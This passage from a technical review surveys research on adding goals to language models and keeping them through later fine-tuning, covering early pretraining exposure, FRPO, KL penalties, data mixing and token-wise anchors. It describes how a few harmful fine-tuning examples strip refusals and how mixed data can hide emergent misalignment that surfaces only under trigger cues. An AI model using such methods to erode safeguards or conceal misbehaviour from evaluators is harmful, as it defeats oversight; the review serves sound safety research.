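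The examples were consistent with either motive for the clerk, and the documents determined which one the model acted on. In new cases where the principles conflict, the model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favored the opposite principle. After this change, the charter model followed the charter 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

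In conversation, the first model still recited and endorsed the charter about as much as before. An interview or a questionnaire would not have revealed the change, which is a serious objection to judging early training by multiple-choice answers.

The documents were also an unreliable way to teach rules that the examples left out. When the examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses, the documents about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter one. Even that gain shrank when plain descriptions replaced the documents that showed a clerk applying the two clauses. When RL replaced the worked examples in another model, the documents made a difference of 8 percentage points instead of 34.

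The setting is artificial, and most results come from a single run. All arms used ordinary fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show how anchoring would have changed the results. A penalty for drifting from the document-trained model might have kept the model following the charter if it had covered cases where the two principles conflict. But a developer who could identify those cases could also have removed the 164 bad examples.

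### Larger models and changing goals

The models that had the new goal in their data from the start were small, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The much larger models in these studies received it only after pretraining. The effect of model size also differed between experiments. With specialist text, the benefit of early exposure grew as model size increased from 300 million to 3 billion parameters, perhaps because larger models memorize a small dataset more readily during fine-tuning. In the safety experiment, models that saw verdicts only in chat training got better at quickly recognizing unsafe text as size increased, but at 4 billion parameters they still trailed models that saw verdicts earlier. Li and colleagues suggest that a larger model might need the verdicts in only the last part of pretraining.

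A goal built into pretraining also takes a lot of compute to revise. A company may change its rules on medical advice several times a year, and *SpecAlign* (2026) describes the main difficulty as adapting an existing base model to an updated specification quickly, without costly retraining. Its method generates new training examples directly from the policy document. In the study of documents about AI, changing the goal in the full version means training on about 550 billion tokens again, while the version with a short last stage needs 1 billion, or about 0.2% as many. The version with the short last stage made misaligned choices 2 percentage points more often.

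The cost of revising a goal matters more if early training fixes the goal firmly. If 164 examples can reverse what a model learned from 190 million tokens, a developer can easily correct a mistaken goal, but a careless customer can just as easily remove a good one. If early training fixes a goal firmly, the customer is less of a danger, but the developer has to get the goal right before paying for pretraining. Specialist knowledge mostly avoids this dilemma because facts, such as those of chemistry, rarely need to be taken back. Rules about what a model should refuse change often, which makes it more attractive to add them late in pretraining than from the first step.

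## Whether the added goal survives later fine-tuning

Two models can get the same test scores right after a developer adds a goal and still differ after the next round of training. Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests whenever two of its weights, x and y, add up to 1. One model has x = 1 and y = 0, and another has x = 0 and y = 1, so both pass every refusal test. A customer then fine-tunes both on legal contracts, which pushes x toward 0 and doesn't change y. The first model stops refusing dangerous requests, while the second still refuses them.

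How a developer adds the goal may affect which kind of solution the model learns. Feng and colleagues tested this by putting some of the target data into pretraining.

### Three stages of training

The researchers trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters in three stages. They first pretrained the models on web pages, using about 10 billion tokens for the small models and 20 billion for the larger ones. For the early-exposure models, they mixed in up to one full pass of the target data, which came to at most 300 million tokens, or about 3% of the small models' pretraining. They then post-trained the models on the target data alone until held-out loss stopped improving. Finally, to simulate a customer's fine-tuning, they trained the models on 200 million tokens of other data.

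The target data was either music text or FLAN, a collection of instructions with answers. Feng and colleagues then trained the music models on chemistry or instructions, and the instruction models on chemistry or music, which makes four pipelines. They call the loss on the target data the immediate loss after the second stage and the retained loss after the third. They also tracked loss on the customer's data and on web text. They used loss rather than test scores because models this small score close to chance on many tests.

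In the first experiment, the models learned music and then chemistry, and only the share of the music data included in pretraining varied. The immediate loss hardly changed with that share, but the retained loss fell as the share rose. This held for music datasets of 30, 150 and 300 million tokens. However, the models with more music in pretraining had also trained on more music in total.

### One pass over the data, divided differently

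The second experiment removed that difference. Every model trained on each piece of music exactly once, either in pretraining or in post-training. The splits ranged from all the music in post-training to all of it in pretraining, with no post-training stage. These two extremes closely match anchored fine-tuning and joint training, except that the post-training extreme had no anchor.

Saving all the music data for post-training gave the lowest music loss immediately afterward. But after the models were fine-tuned on chemistry, those that had trained on some of the music during pretraining were better at music. A developer who tested the models only before the chemistry stage would therefore choose the schedule that preserves music performance least well during later fine-tuning.

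Feng and colleagues conclude that it is best to put some, but not all, of the music data in pretraining. But they also report that the music loss after fine-tuning on chemistry kept falling as more of the music data moved into pretraining, which would make putting all of it there best for retention alone. A split is easier to defend as a compromise for a developer who cares about performance both before and after the customer's fine-tuning. They tested only music followed by chemistry, with one learning rate for the chemistry stage.

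The researchers then varied the learning rates and other settings and compared the frontiers of the trade-off between retained loss and the customer's loss. In models with 135 million parameters, early exposure improved the frontier in all four pipelines. In models with 1 billion, it improved the frontier when the target was music, but not noticeably when the target was FLAN. It also helped with Tulu 3, a more modern instruction set that includes chat, code and safety data. The evidence is thus more mixed for behaviors such as refusing than for specialist knowledge.

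Changing the post-training stage alone also made the target skill last longer. In the 1-billion-parameter models without early exposure, dropout moved the frontier well past the baseline, but it made the models worse at web text in many of the runs that also used early exposure. Replaying web text during post-training helped the small models but had little effect on retained loss in the larger ones. Combining early exposure, dropout and replay gave the best frontier at 1 billion parameters.

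Feng and colleagues also ran a check at a larger scale by training the supervised fine-tuned version of OLMo-2-7B, a public model, on chemistry. The model forgot fine-tuning examples less if they were familiar, meaning that the base model had already predicted them well. Among examples that the model predicted equally well before the chemistry training, it forgot the familiar ones about a quarter as much as the others. This fits the early-exposure results, but the researchers couldn't control what the base model had learned, and familiar examples may differ from unfamiliar ones in other ways.

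### Why early data might last

Feng and colleagues explain the effect with a two-layer linear network. Its output is the input multiplied by two weight matrices in turn, and each feature has a strength equal to the product of one weight from each layer. The model has three kinds of feature:

- Invariant features need the same strength for web text, music and chemistry.
- Inconsistent features need more strength for music than for web text or chemistry.
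- Specialized features matter only for music, and the other two kinds of data never activate them.

A network that starts with tiny weights learns its strongest features first. Ordinary web text gives a specialized feature no signal, so pretraining never learns it. If a share α of the pretraining data is music and the feature needs strength s, its signal is αs. To be learned before an inconsistent feature, it must satisfy

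αs > (1 − α) · (strength needed for web text) + α · (strength needed for music),

where the strengths on the right belong to the inconsistent feature. Suppose that feature needs 0.1 for web text and 2 for music. A specialized feature with s = 5 then requires a music share of about 3.2%, and one with s = 20 requires only about 0.6%. A small share of music is enough if the feature is strong.

The model is then post-trained on music. The gradient for each of a feature's two weights is proportional to the other weight, so if both are zero, neither moves, however large the error. A model without early exposure therefore can't learn the specialized feature and has to raise the inconsistent one. Training on chemistry then lowers the inconsistent feature again but produces no gradient for the specialized feature. The table follows one feature of each kind with s = 5, assuming that chemistry needs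 0.1 from the inconsistent feature, as web text does. The loss is the sum of the squared errors on music.

| Model | Inconsistent feature | Specialized feature | Music loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early exposure, after music | 2 | 0 | 25 |
| No early exposure, after chemistry | 0.1 | 0 | 28.6 |
| Early exposure, after music | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Early exposure, after chemistry | 0 | 5 | 4 |

The theorem covers the rise in loss during the last stage, which is 3.6 without early exposure and zero with it. This result requires pretraining to stop before the early-exposure model has learned both features. Otherwise, fine-tuning on chemistry would damage both models equally, though the early-exposure model would still end with a much lower loss. The missing feature's strength must also be exactly zero, because even a tiny strength would grow exponentially during post-training, and a long enough run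 would learn the feature. Finally, training on the customer's data must not change the specialized feature, which is plausible for chemistry after music but not for a second music dataset.

Two of the paper's conditions also contradict each other. One makes the specialized feature less than half as strong as the inconsistent feature's shift between web text and music. The other, the inequality above, makes it stronger than the inconsistent feature itself. Dropping the first condition, as the example does, repairs the argument, provided post-training gets close to its targets. But early exposure then also lowers the immediate loss, from 25 to 4 in the example, whereas the immediate losses in the first experiment were nearly equal. The linear model gives a plausible reason why the effect of early data lasts, but it doesn't reproduce the finding that the advantage is hidden at first.

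It also provides little evidence about anchors. The theoretical post-training stage penalizes moving away from the pretrained weights, but in the proof the learned features reach their music targets almost exactly, as if the penalty had no effect.

### Training a policy to withstand drift

A developer who can't repeat pretraining can try to make the goal durable while adding it. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, propose an RL method, FRPO, that maximizes the reward the model would still earn after the worst fine-tuning within a given distance. With Q standing for the policy after a customer's fine-tuning, the objective is

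max over π of [ min over Q of E_Q[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ], where the average KL(Q ‖ π) is at most ρ.

The last term of the objective is the usual anchor to the starting model. The limit ρ sets how far the customer may move the policy, and the method can be used without knowing the customer's data.

The worst Q has a familiar form. It multiplies the probability of each response by exp(−r/λ) and rescales, which is the anchored optimum from the second section with the sign of the reward reversed. A larger ρ means a smaller λ. Substituting this Q turns the reward part of the objective into

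−λ · log E_π[exp(−r/λ)],

apart from a constant. Take one policy that scores 0.9 for safety on every response, and another that scores 1 on nine responses out of ten and 0 on the tenth. Ordinary RL rates them equally. With λ = 0.2, the first still gets 0.9 but the second gets only 0.45, because a small change could make its rare failures common. When λ is large, the expression is close to the average reward minus its variance divided by 2λ. FRPO estimates it from the same sampled responses that GRPO uses, so it needs no extra computation.

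For the safety tests, the researchers trained Mistral and Qwen models with 7 billion parameters on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, adjusting β so that every model drifted about equally far from its starting point. FRPO and GRPO gave similar safety scores at this stage. After supervised fine-tuning on general instructions or school mathematics, the FRPO models refused more harmful requests than the GRPO models and learned the new material about as well. The Mistral models, for example, scored 56.2% on the mathematics after FRPO and 55.5% after GRPO. FRPO also did better across 48 combinations of dataset, learning rate, training length and fine-tuning method. When the later stage was RL for helpfulness, however, the settings that kept more safety gained slightly less helpfulness, so FRPO offered a different trade-off between the two instead of a clear improvement.

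The most precise numbers come from mathematics. Sabbaghi and colleagues used RL to raise a Qwen model's accuracy on MATH500 from 56.6% to about 73%, then fine-tuned it on 25,000 coding examples. The table shows accuracy in percent. Results after the coding stage are averages over three fine-tuning runs.

| Mathematics training | MATH500 before coding | MATH500 after coding | Coding test after coding |
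|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0 | 42.3 | 62.5 |
| FRPO, λ = 10 | 73.0 | 44.5 | 62.2 |
| FRPO, λ = 2 | 73.0 | 64.5 | 62.4 |
| FRPO, λ = 0.5 | 73.4 | 53.6 | 61.8 |
| FRPO, λ = 0.1 | 71.6 | 54.6 | 61.7 |

After the coding stage, the GRPO model was worse at mathematics than it had been before any RL, while the best FRPO model kept about half of its gain. In theory, λ should be near σ/√(2ρ), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward and ρ is the limit on drift. Values of this size worked best in both experiments, but the match is loose because the derivation uses drift over a whole response and the researchers used drift per token. Total drift over hundreds of tokens is far larger, which makes the recommended λ far smaller.

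A weaker anchor to the starting model made safety more durable, provided the anchor was strong enough to keep the model helpful. FRPO could then move further from the starting model and find policies whose reward fell less under later changes. A developer who strengthens the anchor by raising β to protect old abilities may therefore make the new goal more fragile. Sabbaghi and colleagues also combined GRPO with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights where nearby weights also have a low loss. This preserved more safety than GRPO alone but less than FRPO did.

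### Do models revert toward pretraining?

A more pessimistic account is that any goal added after pretraining tends to wear off. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity and argue for it using data compression. A model that gives a text probability p can encode it in about −log₂ p bits, so learning to predict text is the same as learning to compress it. They consider a model trained on a pretraining dataset, a much smaller alignment dataset and a third dataset that is smaller still. By their theorem, as the third dataset grows, compression of the alignment data changes about k times as fast as compression of the pretraining data, where k is the size of the pretraining dataset divided by the size of the alignment dataset. If pretraining used 10,000 times as much text, compression of the alignment data should be thousands of times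 more sensitive. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker one further.

The main weakness is that the theorem is supposed to explain training in sequence, but it describes one model trained on all three datasets together. In joint training, a dataset's influence depends on its share of the total. In fine-tuning, every update comes from the newest data, however little of it there is, and the result depends on the order of training and the learning rate.

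The theorem also assumes that all three datasets spread their probability over the same possible texts, independently and according to a Pareto distribution. Ji and colleagues name the choice of distribution as their main theoretical limitation. If the datasets instead had no texts in common, and there were a million pretraining documents, 1,000 alignment documents and 100 new ones, adding the new documents would cut the pretraining and alignment shares by the same 0.01%, so the loss on each would rise by the same amount. The theorem's sign is also a problem. The paper defines its normalized compression rate as a constant minus the code length, so a higher rate means better prediction, but the theorem has this rate rising for both datasets, which Ji and colleagues interpret as damage.

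One experiment compared three checkpoints saved during supervised fine-tuning. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's responses gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. But the later checkpoint had already trained on the data that shaped the earlier one's responses, which could lower its loss even if the model had no tendency to revert to its pretrained state.

In the other experiment, Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given more of the first kind of training performed better at first, but declined faster and ended up worse. The decline then slowed, as it would if the models were approaching their pretraining behavior. The decline was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. But the later data taught the opposite of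 the goal, so this doesn't show that models revert when a customer trains them on something unrelated.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain the rebound without a special pull toward pretraining. Each step of supervised fine-tuning lowers the probability of what the model currently predicts and raises that of the training text. In the simplest version of their theory, the lowering part pushes alignment by an amount proportional to

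−P · Σ aᵢ² + (1 − P) · Σ bⱼ²,

where P is the probability of an aligned response, and aᵢ and bⱼ are the shares of the different responses within the aligned and misaligned groups. Take a model that refuses 90% of the time and has ten equally common harmful answers. If it always refuses in the same words, the push is −0.89. If it has ten equally common refusals, the push is only −0.08. A model with varied refusals should therefore rebound less, and Huang and colleagues saw this in controlled safety experiments. The formula also predicts that a strongly misaligned model will rebound toward alignment, which fits a test in which Ji and colleagues reversed the order of the good and bad examples.

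Added goals sometimes survive later fine-tuning. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) measures the fraction of the gain from safety training that remains after helpfulness training. The gains largely persisted for every starting model and setting tested.

Some apparent reversion is also a side effect of fine-tuning in general. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) trained models to stop following cues in their prompts, then fine-tuned them for 125 steps on harmless instructions. Gemma models lost 19% to 45% of the improvement, depending on the training method. But cue following also rose in the original model after the same fine-tuning. With that rise subtracted, the losses were too small to distinguish from random variation between runs.

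### How the next task matters

Whether the added goal lasts also depends on what the model is trained on next. In *Mind the Domain Gap*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-4B on the same 19,000 mathematics examples, one with supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's solutions and one with GRPO. They then trained both copies for ten supervised steps on incorrect mathematics, incorrect code or news summaries. The table shows the share of mathematical accuracy that remained, averaged over three tests.

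| Later training | Learned with supervised fine-tuning | Learned with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect mathematics | 50.0% | 49.7% |
| Incorrect code | 78.0% | 84.3% |
| News summaries | 72.6% | 95.0% |

RL's advantage disappeared when the later fine-tuning worked directly against the skill. The large gap after fine-tuning on news summaries comes mostly from two short competition exams. On MATH500, the larger test, the supervised model kept 97% of its accuracy and the GRPO model kept 99%.

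Jiang and colleagues suggest a reason for the pattern. They split each weight matrix's update into separate directions, ordered by size. Keeping only the eight largest directions per matrix preserved 83% of the GRPO model's gain but 27% of the supervised model's. Removing just the largest direction hurt the GRPO model more than the supervised one. A skill concentrated in a few directions can survive later training, but is vulnerable if that training changes those directions. Supervised training on correct solutions from the GRPO model recovered much of the GRPO model's durability, so the source of the examples seems to explain part of the difference.

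This fits the linear model's assumption that later data does not change the specialized features. It also fits the clerk experiment by Baines and colleagues, in which the few examples that undid the goal concerned the same decisions.

### Timing, amount or method

Timing matters even when the amount of data is fixed, as the divided-pass experiment shows for music. It is less certain how far this extends to behavior. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compares a version of Qwen3-32B that had only alignment fine-tuning with one that was first midtrained on documents about the desired behavior. During later harmless training, the first version lost 88% of the added effect at its worst point, and the second lost 39%. But the second had also trained on more relevant text, and each result comes from a single run.

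FRPO, dropout and on-policy examples also made skills last longer, without changing pretraining. None of these experiments compared early exposure with FRPO, and the post-hoc arm in the fixed-budget test used plain supervised training. The evidence therefore shows that early data works better than plain supervised training afterward, but not whether it works better than the best post-hoc method.

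Feng and colleagues also used supervised training in all their later stages, so their results don't cover preference training or RL, whether used to add the goal or in the customer's fine-tuning. A skill learned through RL may already withstand unrelated training well, in which case early exposure would help less. Preference training directly lowers the probability of rejected responses, so it could erode a goal in ways that supervised training doesn't. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) examines whether the last stretch of pretraining text changes how much DPO or RL erodes a model's refusals.

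## Keeping a safe model safe during new training: drift penalty or mixed-in data

When a customer fine-tunes a model, the developer can protect the model's safety by penalizing drift or by mixing other examples into the customer's data. Experiments that try both on the same model come closest to a direct comparison of anchoring and joint training. But they compare the two only within fine-tuning, so they provide little evidence about the effect of changing pretraining.

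Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behavior from a narrow fine-tuning task to unrelated requests. For example, a model fine-tuned to write code with hidden security flaws may suggest self-harm to someone who asks an everyday lifestyle question.

### The two defenses on the same data

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly bad answers in code, law, medicine and security, with 5,400 examples in each area. One defense added λ times the KL divergence from the original model to the training loss, computed on the same bad data. Another penalized the squared distance between the internal activations of the original and fine-tuned models. Other defenses mixed in harmless requests and answers from a public instruction dataset, in amounts equal to 1% to 50% of the bad data.

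A judge model scored the answers for alignment and coherence. Broad misalignment is the share of answers to general questions that are harmful but coherent, and narrow learning is the same share on held-out questions from the training area. The researchers wanted narrow learning to stay high, since a customer may have a good reason to want flawed code, such as training people to review it. The table gives their results in percent, averaged over the four areas.

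| Training | Broad misalignment | Narrow learning | Incoherent general answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| Activation penalty | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 |
| 5% random examples | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| 5% selected examples | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |
| 5% answers from the original model | 2.4 | 37.2 | 12.9 |

The KL penalty and the mixtures all removed most of the broad misalignment, but the penalty also halved narrow learning. Changing the penalty's weight, λ, didn't solve this. At λ = 0.03, the model learned the narrow task almost fully, but its broad misalignment was 10.7%. At λ = 0.3, broad misalignment nearly disappeared, but narrow learning fell to 4.5%. Mixing in selected examples gave a better trade-off between these two measures than the penalty did at any λ tested, although the penalty kept the model far more coherent.

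The activation penalty had almost no effect, even when the researchers raised its weight a hundredfold. It was probably too weak throughout that range, so the result is weak evidence about how a stronger penalty would perform.

### Why the penalty blocked some harmless tasks

The model uses the same weights for all its answers, so limiting the change in its medical advice also limits the change in its other answers. But the penalty also hinders harmless changes that the customer wants.

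Kaczér and colleagues tested whether these methods hinder learning, using arithmetic in which the symbols had new meanings. In one version, "+" meant multiply and "×" meant add, so 4 + 2 was 8. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the three altered versions to between 30% and 38%. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%, where it had been before training. Mixing in selected examples didn't hinder learning.

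The penalty did not hurt performance on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The model started at zero and reached 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. This is probably because the original model strongly predicted the usual meaning of "+", but had no such strong predictions about Faroese answers. An anchor may therefore interfere less with unfamiliar tasks than with tasks that contradict what the model has learned.

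The complete failure in arithmetic is still surprising at λ = 0.1. Suppose the original model gives the new answer one chance in 1,000. If the penalty is KL(new ‖ ref), the combined loss for that single choice is lowest when the new model gives the answer about 97% of the time. Either the single pass over the data was too short, or the program applied a stronger penalty than the stated λ implies. The researchers had also chosen λ on the misaligned datasets, so another value might have let the model learn the arithmetic.

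In a small test with RL on school mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 66.3% before training. After training, it scored 90.7% without a defense, 87.7% with a KL weight of 0.1 and 61.3% with a weight of 1. Alternating the RL batches with ordinary instruction examples gave 91.3% when those examples made up 5% of the data. The comparison used only 100 test problems, but it fits the earlier calculation of how much a KL penalty limits improvement.

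### Which examples to mix in

In the 7-billion-parameter model, raising the share of random examples from 5% to 20% cut broad misalignment from 2.2% to 1.2%, but incoherent answers rose from 18.5% to 29.6%. Other models had written most of the answers in that dataset. When the mixed-in answers came from the original Qwen model instead, responding to the same kind of prompts, a 20% share led to only 14.5% incoherent answers. This suggests that the incoherence came from imitating unfamiliar answers, as in the experiments on off-policy training.

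To select better examples, Kaczér and colleagues compared the original model with models that they had deliberately misaligned on the other areas. They scored each example by

(L_mis − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε),

where L is the average loss per token of the answer, and ε is a small constant that keeps very low losses from dominating the ranking. An answer with a loss of 1.5 under the misaligned models and 1.0 under the original scores about 0.5. Training on it pushes against the shift toward misalignment, because that shift would raise its loss. A random recipe that both kinds of model predict equally well provides no such push.

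Most of the highest-scoring answers were refusals, which made the model's answers to general questions less coherent, so the researchers removed answers that began with words such as "sorry" or "cannot". With the remaining examples, they could raise the dose to 50% and reduce broad misalignment to 0.2%, while incoherence stayed at 13.4%. The formula may also help coherence because a low loss under the original model raises the score, which favors answers close to what that model would have written.

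The case for selecting examples was weaker in the 32-billion-parameter model. Without a defense, its broad misalignment was 30.3%. A 5% dose reduced this to 4.5% with selected examples and 5.2% with random ones, while the KL penalty reduced it to 2.8%. Random mixing no longer made the answers less coherent, and with a 5% dose of the model's own answers, only 1.8% of responses were incoherent. The penalty again reduced the narrow learning by more than half. At a 50% dose, selection again had a clear advantage, with 0.3% broad misalignment compared with 1.0% for random examples. Each figure comes from a single run.

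### Defenses that wear off or hide the problem

A penalty acts only while it is in the loss. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), also suppressed emergent misalignment with a KL penalty, but that the misalignment spread again after a little further training without it. Soligo and colleagues' explanation is that general misalignment is a more stable solution than narrow misalignment and takes a smaller change in the weights. A provider would therefore need to keep the penalty on through every later round of fine-tuning to stop a model that gives bad answers only about medicine from becoming more generally misaligned. Kaczér and colleagues measured their models at the end of the defended run, so their results don't show whether mixed-in examples protect for longer.

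Mixing has a different weakness. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) finds that adding harmless data to harmful data can hide emergent misalignment instead of removing it. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models trained on such mixtures behaved well in ordinary tests but badly when the prompt contained cues from the harmful data. This is a natural result of joint training, because a model can fit both kinds of example by behaving badly only in contexts that resemble the harmful data, such as insecure code. The paper also finds that on-policy training generally reduces misalignment but doesn't eliminate it.

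Other results also make the success of a 5% mixture less certain. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), adding unrelated chat data to harmful financial, medical and sports advice reduced misalignment only slightly, and the choice of topic mattered far more. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), models seemed to recover after training on a few good examples, but much of that recovery depended on the length of the responses in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

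*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that misalignment scores for identical answers change substantially with the judge and the threshold, and that the scores don't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. In the Qwen experiments, an incoherent answer can't count as misaligned, so a defense that garbles the output would look safer. This makes the larger random mixtures look better than they are, but it can't explain the results for the KL penalty or the selected examples, which made the answers more coherent. When Kaczér and colleagues rescored some of the answers with a stronger judge, the methods ranked in the same order.

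### Stopping sooner

There is also an alternative to both defenses that takes fewer resources. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters on insecure code. They counted misalignment as emergent only if the model was more misaligned than the same model trained on secure code. Only two of the open models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, showed emergent misalignment in both of their training runs.

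These models usually became misaligned only after they had learned most of the coding task. In one run, the largest model had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 and was not yet significantly misaligned. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping early avoided significant misalignment and kept at least 90% of task performance. OpenAI's fine-tuning service gave no access to intermediate checkpoints, so for GPT-4o the researchers cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance.

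Stopping training early didn't prevent misalignment from reckless medical advice. All 12 models tested became misaligned, and no checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the task without becoming misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that medical advice overlaps with the test questions about harm and safety, so the task and the misalignment were harder to separate. No experiment here compares the penalty with mixing on a model larger than 32 billion parameters, although emergent misalignment from insecure code was strongest in the largest models.

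### Protecting the first words of an answer

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals without causing broad misalignment. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that much of this damage happens in the first few tokens of an answer. They compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with their pretrained versions on harmful answers, and the KL divergence at each token was highest at the start and much lower afterward.

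They call this shallow safety alignment. An answer that begins "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely goes on to give dangerous instructions, so safety training can succeed by changing little more than the opening. When the researchers began the pretrained Llama-2-7B's answers with those words, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% without any safety training. Refusals that depend on the opening are also easy to undo. Six fine-tuning updates on 100 harmful examples raised the chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

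Their defense is a fine-tuning loss with a separate anchor strength β_t for each position t in the answer:

−Σ (2/β_t) · log σ( β_t · log( π_θ(y_t) / π_ref(y_t) ) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Both probabilities are conditional on the prompt and the earlier tokens. If the new model makes a training token k times as probable as the original model did, this loss multiplies the usual update for that token by 2/(1 + k^β). At k = 1, the update is unchanged. At k = 10, it shrinks to 2% of its usual size if β = 2 and to 89% if β = 0.1. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The model can therefore learn the body of a new kind of answer while the opening stays close to what the original model would write. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

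| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers: ordinary loss | Harmful answers: token-wise loss | Task score: ordinary loss | Task score: token-wise loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

This anchor needs no safety examples, and it avoids much of the downside of a uniform penalty by focusing on the opening words of a response, where refusals begin. Llama still scored 4.3 points lower in mathematics than with ordinary fine-tuning, which had done little harm to safety on that task. Gemma's score did not fall. The method might also hinder a task that requires unusual opening words. Qi and colleagues tested it on refusals, not on emergent misalignment. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) selects tokens by identity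 instead of position, using the 50 whose probabilities differ most between the safety-trained and base models.

### Penalizing drift on safety prompts

The KL penalty in the Qwen experiments penalized drift on the customer's data, while the mixtures added other prompts. A developer can combine the two by penalizing drift on a small set of safety prompts. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) compared this combined method with several other defenses. The researchers first trained Llama-2-7B to refuse dangerous requests, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics, to which a simulated customer sometimes added harmful examples.

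One defense, a version of Li and Hoiem's method, kept the outputs of the model's last hidden layer close to the original model's on the customer's data. Another, called dark experience replay, stored the original model's logits (its raw scores for each possible token) on 250 safety examples and penalized changes in them. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model answered.

| Training | Clean data | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | 30% harmful |
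|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 66.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| Penalty on the customer's data | 2.8 | 2.7 | 55.6 | 59.9 |
| Penalty on safety examples | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

The penalty on the customer's data failed once a fifth of that data was harmful, while the penalty on safety examples still worked. This fits the earlier finding that an anchor protects best on the inputs used to compute it. However, the model with the safety-example penalty refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with 3.0% for the model with the customer-data penalty. Those refusal rates come from the runs with 10% harmful data. The customer-data penalty's results in those runs need some caution, because the main tables list the same harmful-answer rates for it with clean and 10% harmful data on all three tasks tested, which may be a copying error.

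Elastic weight consolidation did poorly. The model still answered 44.8% of harmful requests after clean mathematics training, and in a separate test on code its score fell from 20.7 to 8.5. Gradient projection, which works like PCGrad but protects only the stored safety examples, did well with clean data, but the rate of harmful answers rose from 0.9% to 16.6% when a tenth of the mathematics data was harmful. Alssum and colleagues attribute this to direct conflict between the harmful and safety examples, which projection methods in general handle poorly.

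### The same examples used in two ways

The model could also train on the safety examples as ordinary data, imitating the supplied answers. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) separated the effect of the examples from that of the loss. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German summaries and science questions, one after another. At each stage they mixed in the same 500 examples, 350 of them refusals of harmful requests and 150 helpful answers to harmless ones. They trained the models to imitate these answers, to match the original model's logits on them, or to do both.

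The table gives the percentage of harmful requests answered and of harmless but suspicious-looking requests refused, averaged over three task orders.

| Training | Mistral: harmful answered | Mistral: harmless refused | Llama: harmful answered | Llama: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| New tasks only | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Imitating the safety answers | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
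| Penalizing drift on them | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Penalizing drift kept both models close to where they started. Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three quarters of the harmless ones. Imitation made Mistral much safer than it had ever been, but also much less willing to help. The drift penalty did better at preserving existing behavior, which is the wrong goal if the original model isn't safe enough. The same penalty worked so well for Alssum and colleagues because their original model had just gone through safety training.

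The methods scored almost the same on the new tasks, so a customer who checked only those scores would miss the rise in refusals. When the mixture contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, Mistral trained with both losses had a refusal rate 11 to 15 percentage points lower on harmless requests, but it also answered 1 to 6 points more of the harmful ones. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested that change on only two task orders and always used 500 safety examples.

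*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) points out that a limit on the average rise in safety loss over those examples still allows the loss on a few prompts to rise sharply if it stays the same on most. With a limit of 0.1, for instance, the loss on 2% of the prompts could rise by 5, making the intended refusal about 150 times less probable on each.

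## When the new goal is measured with errors

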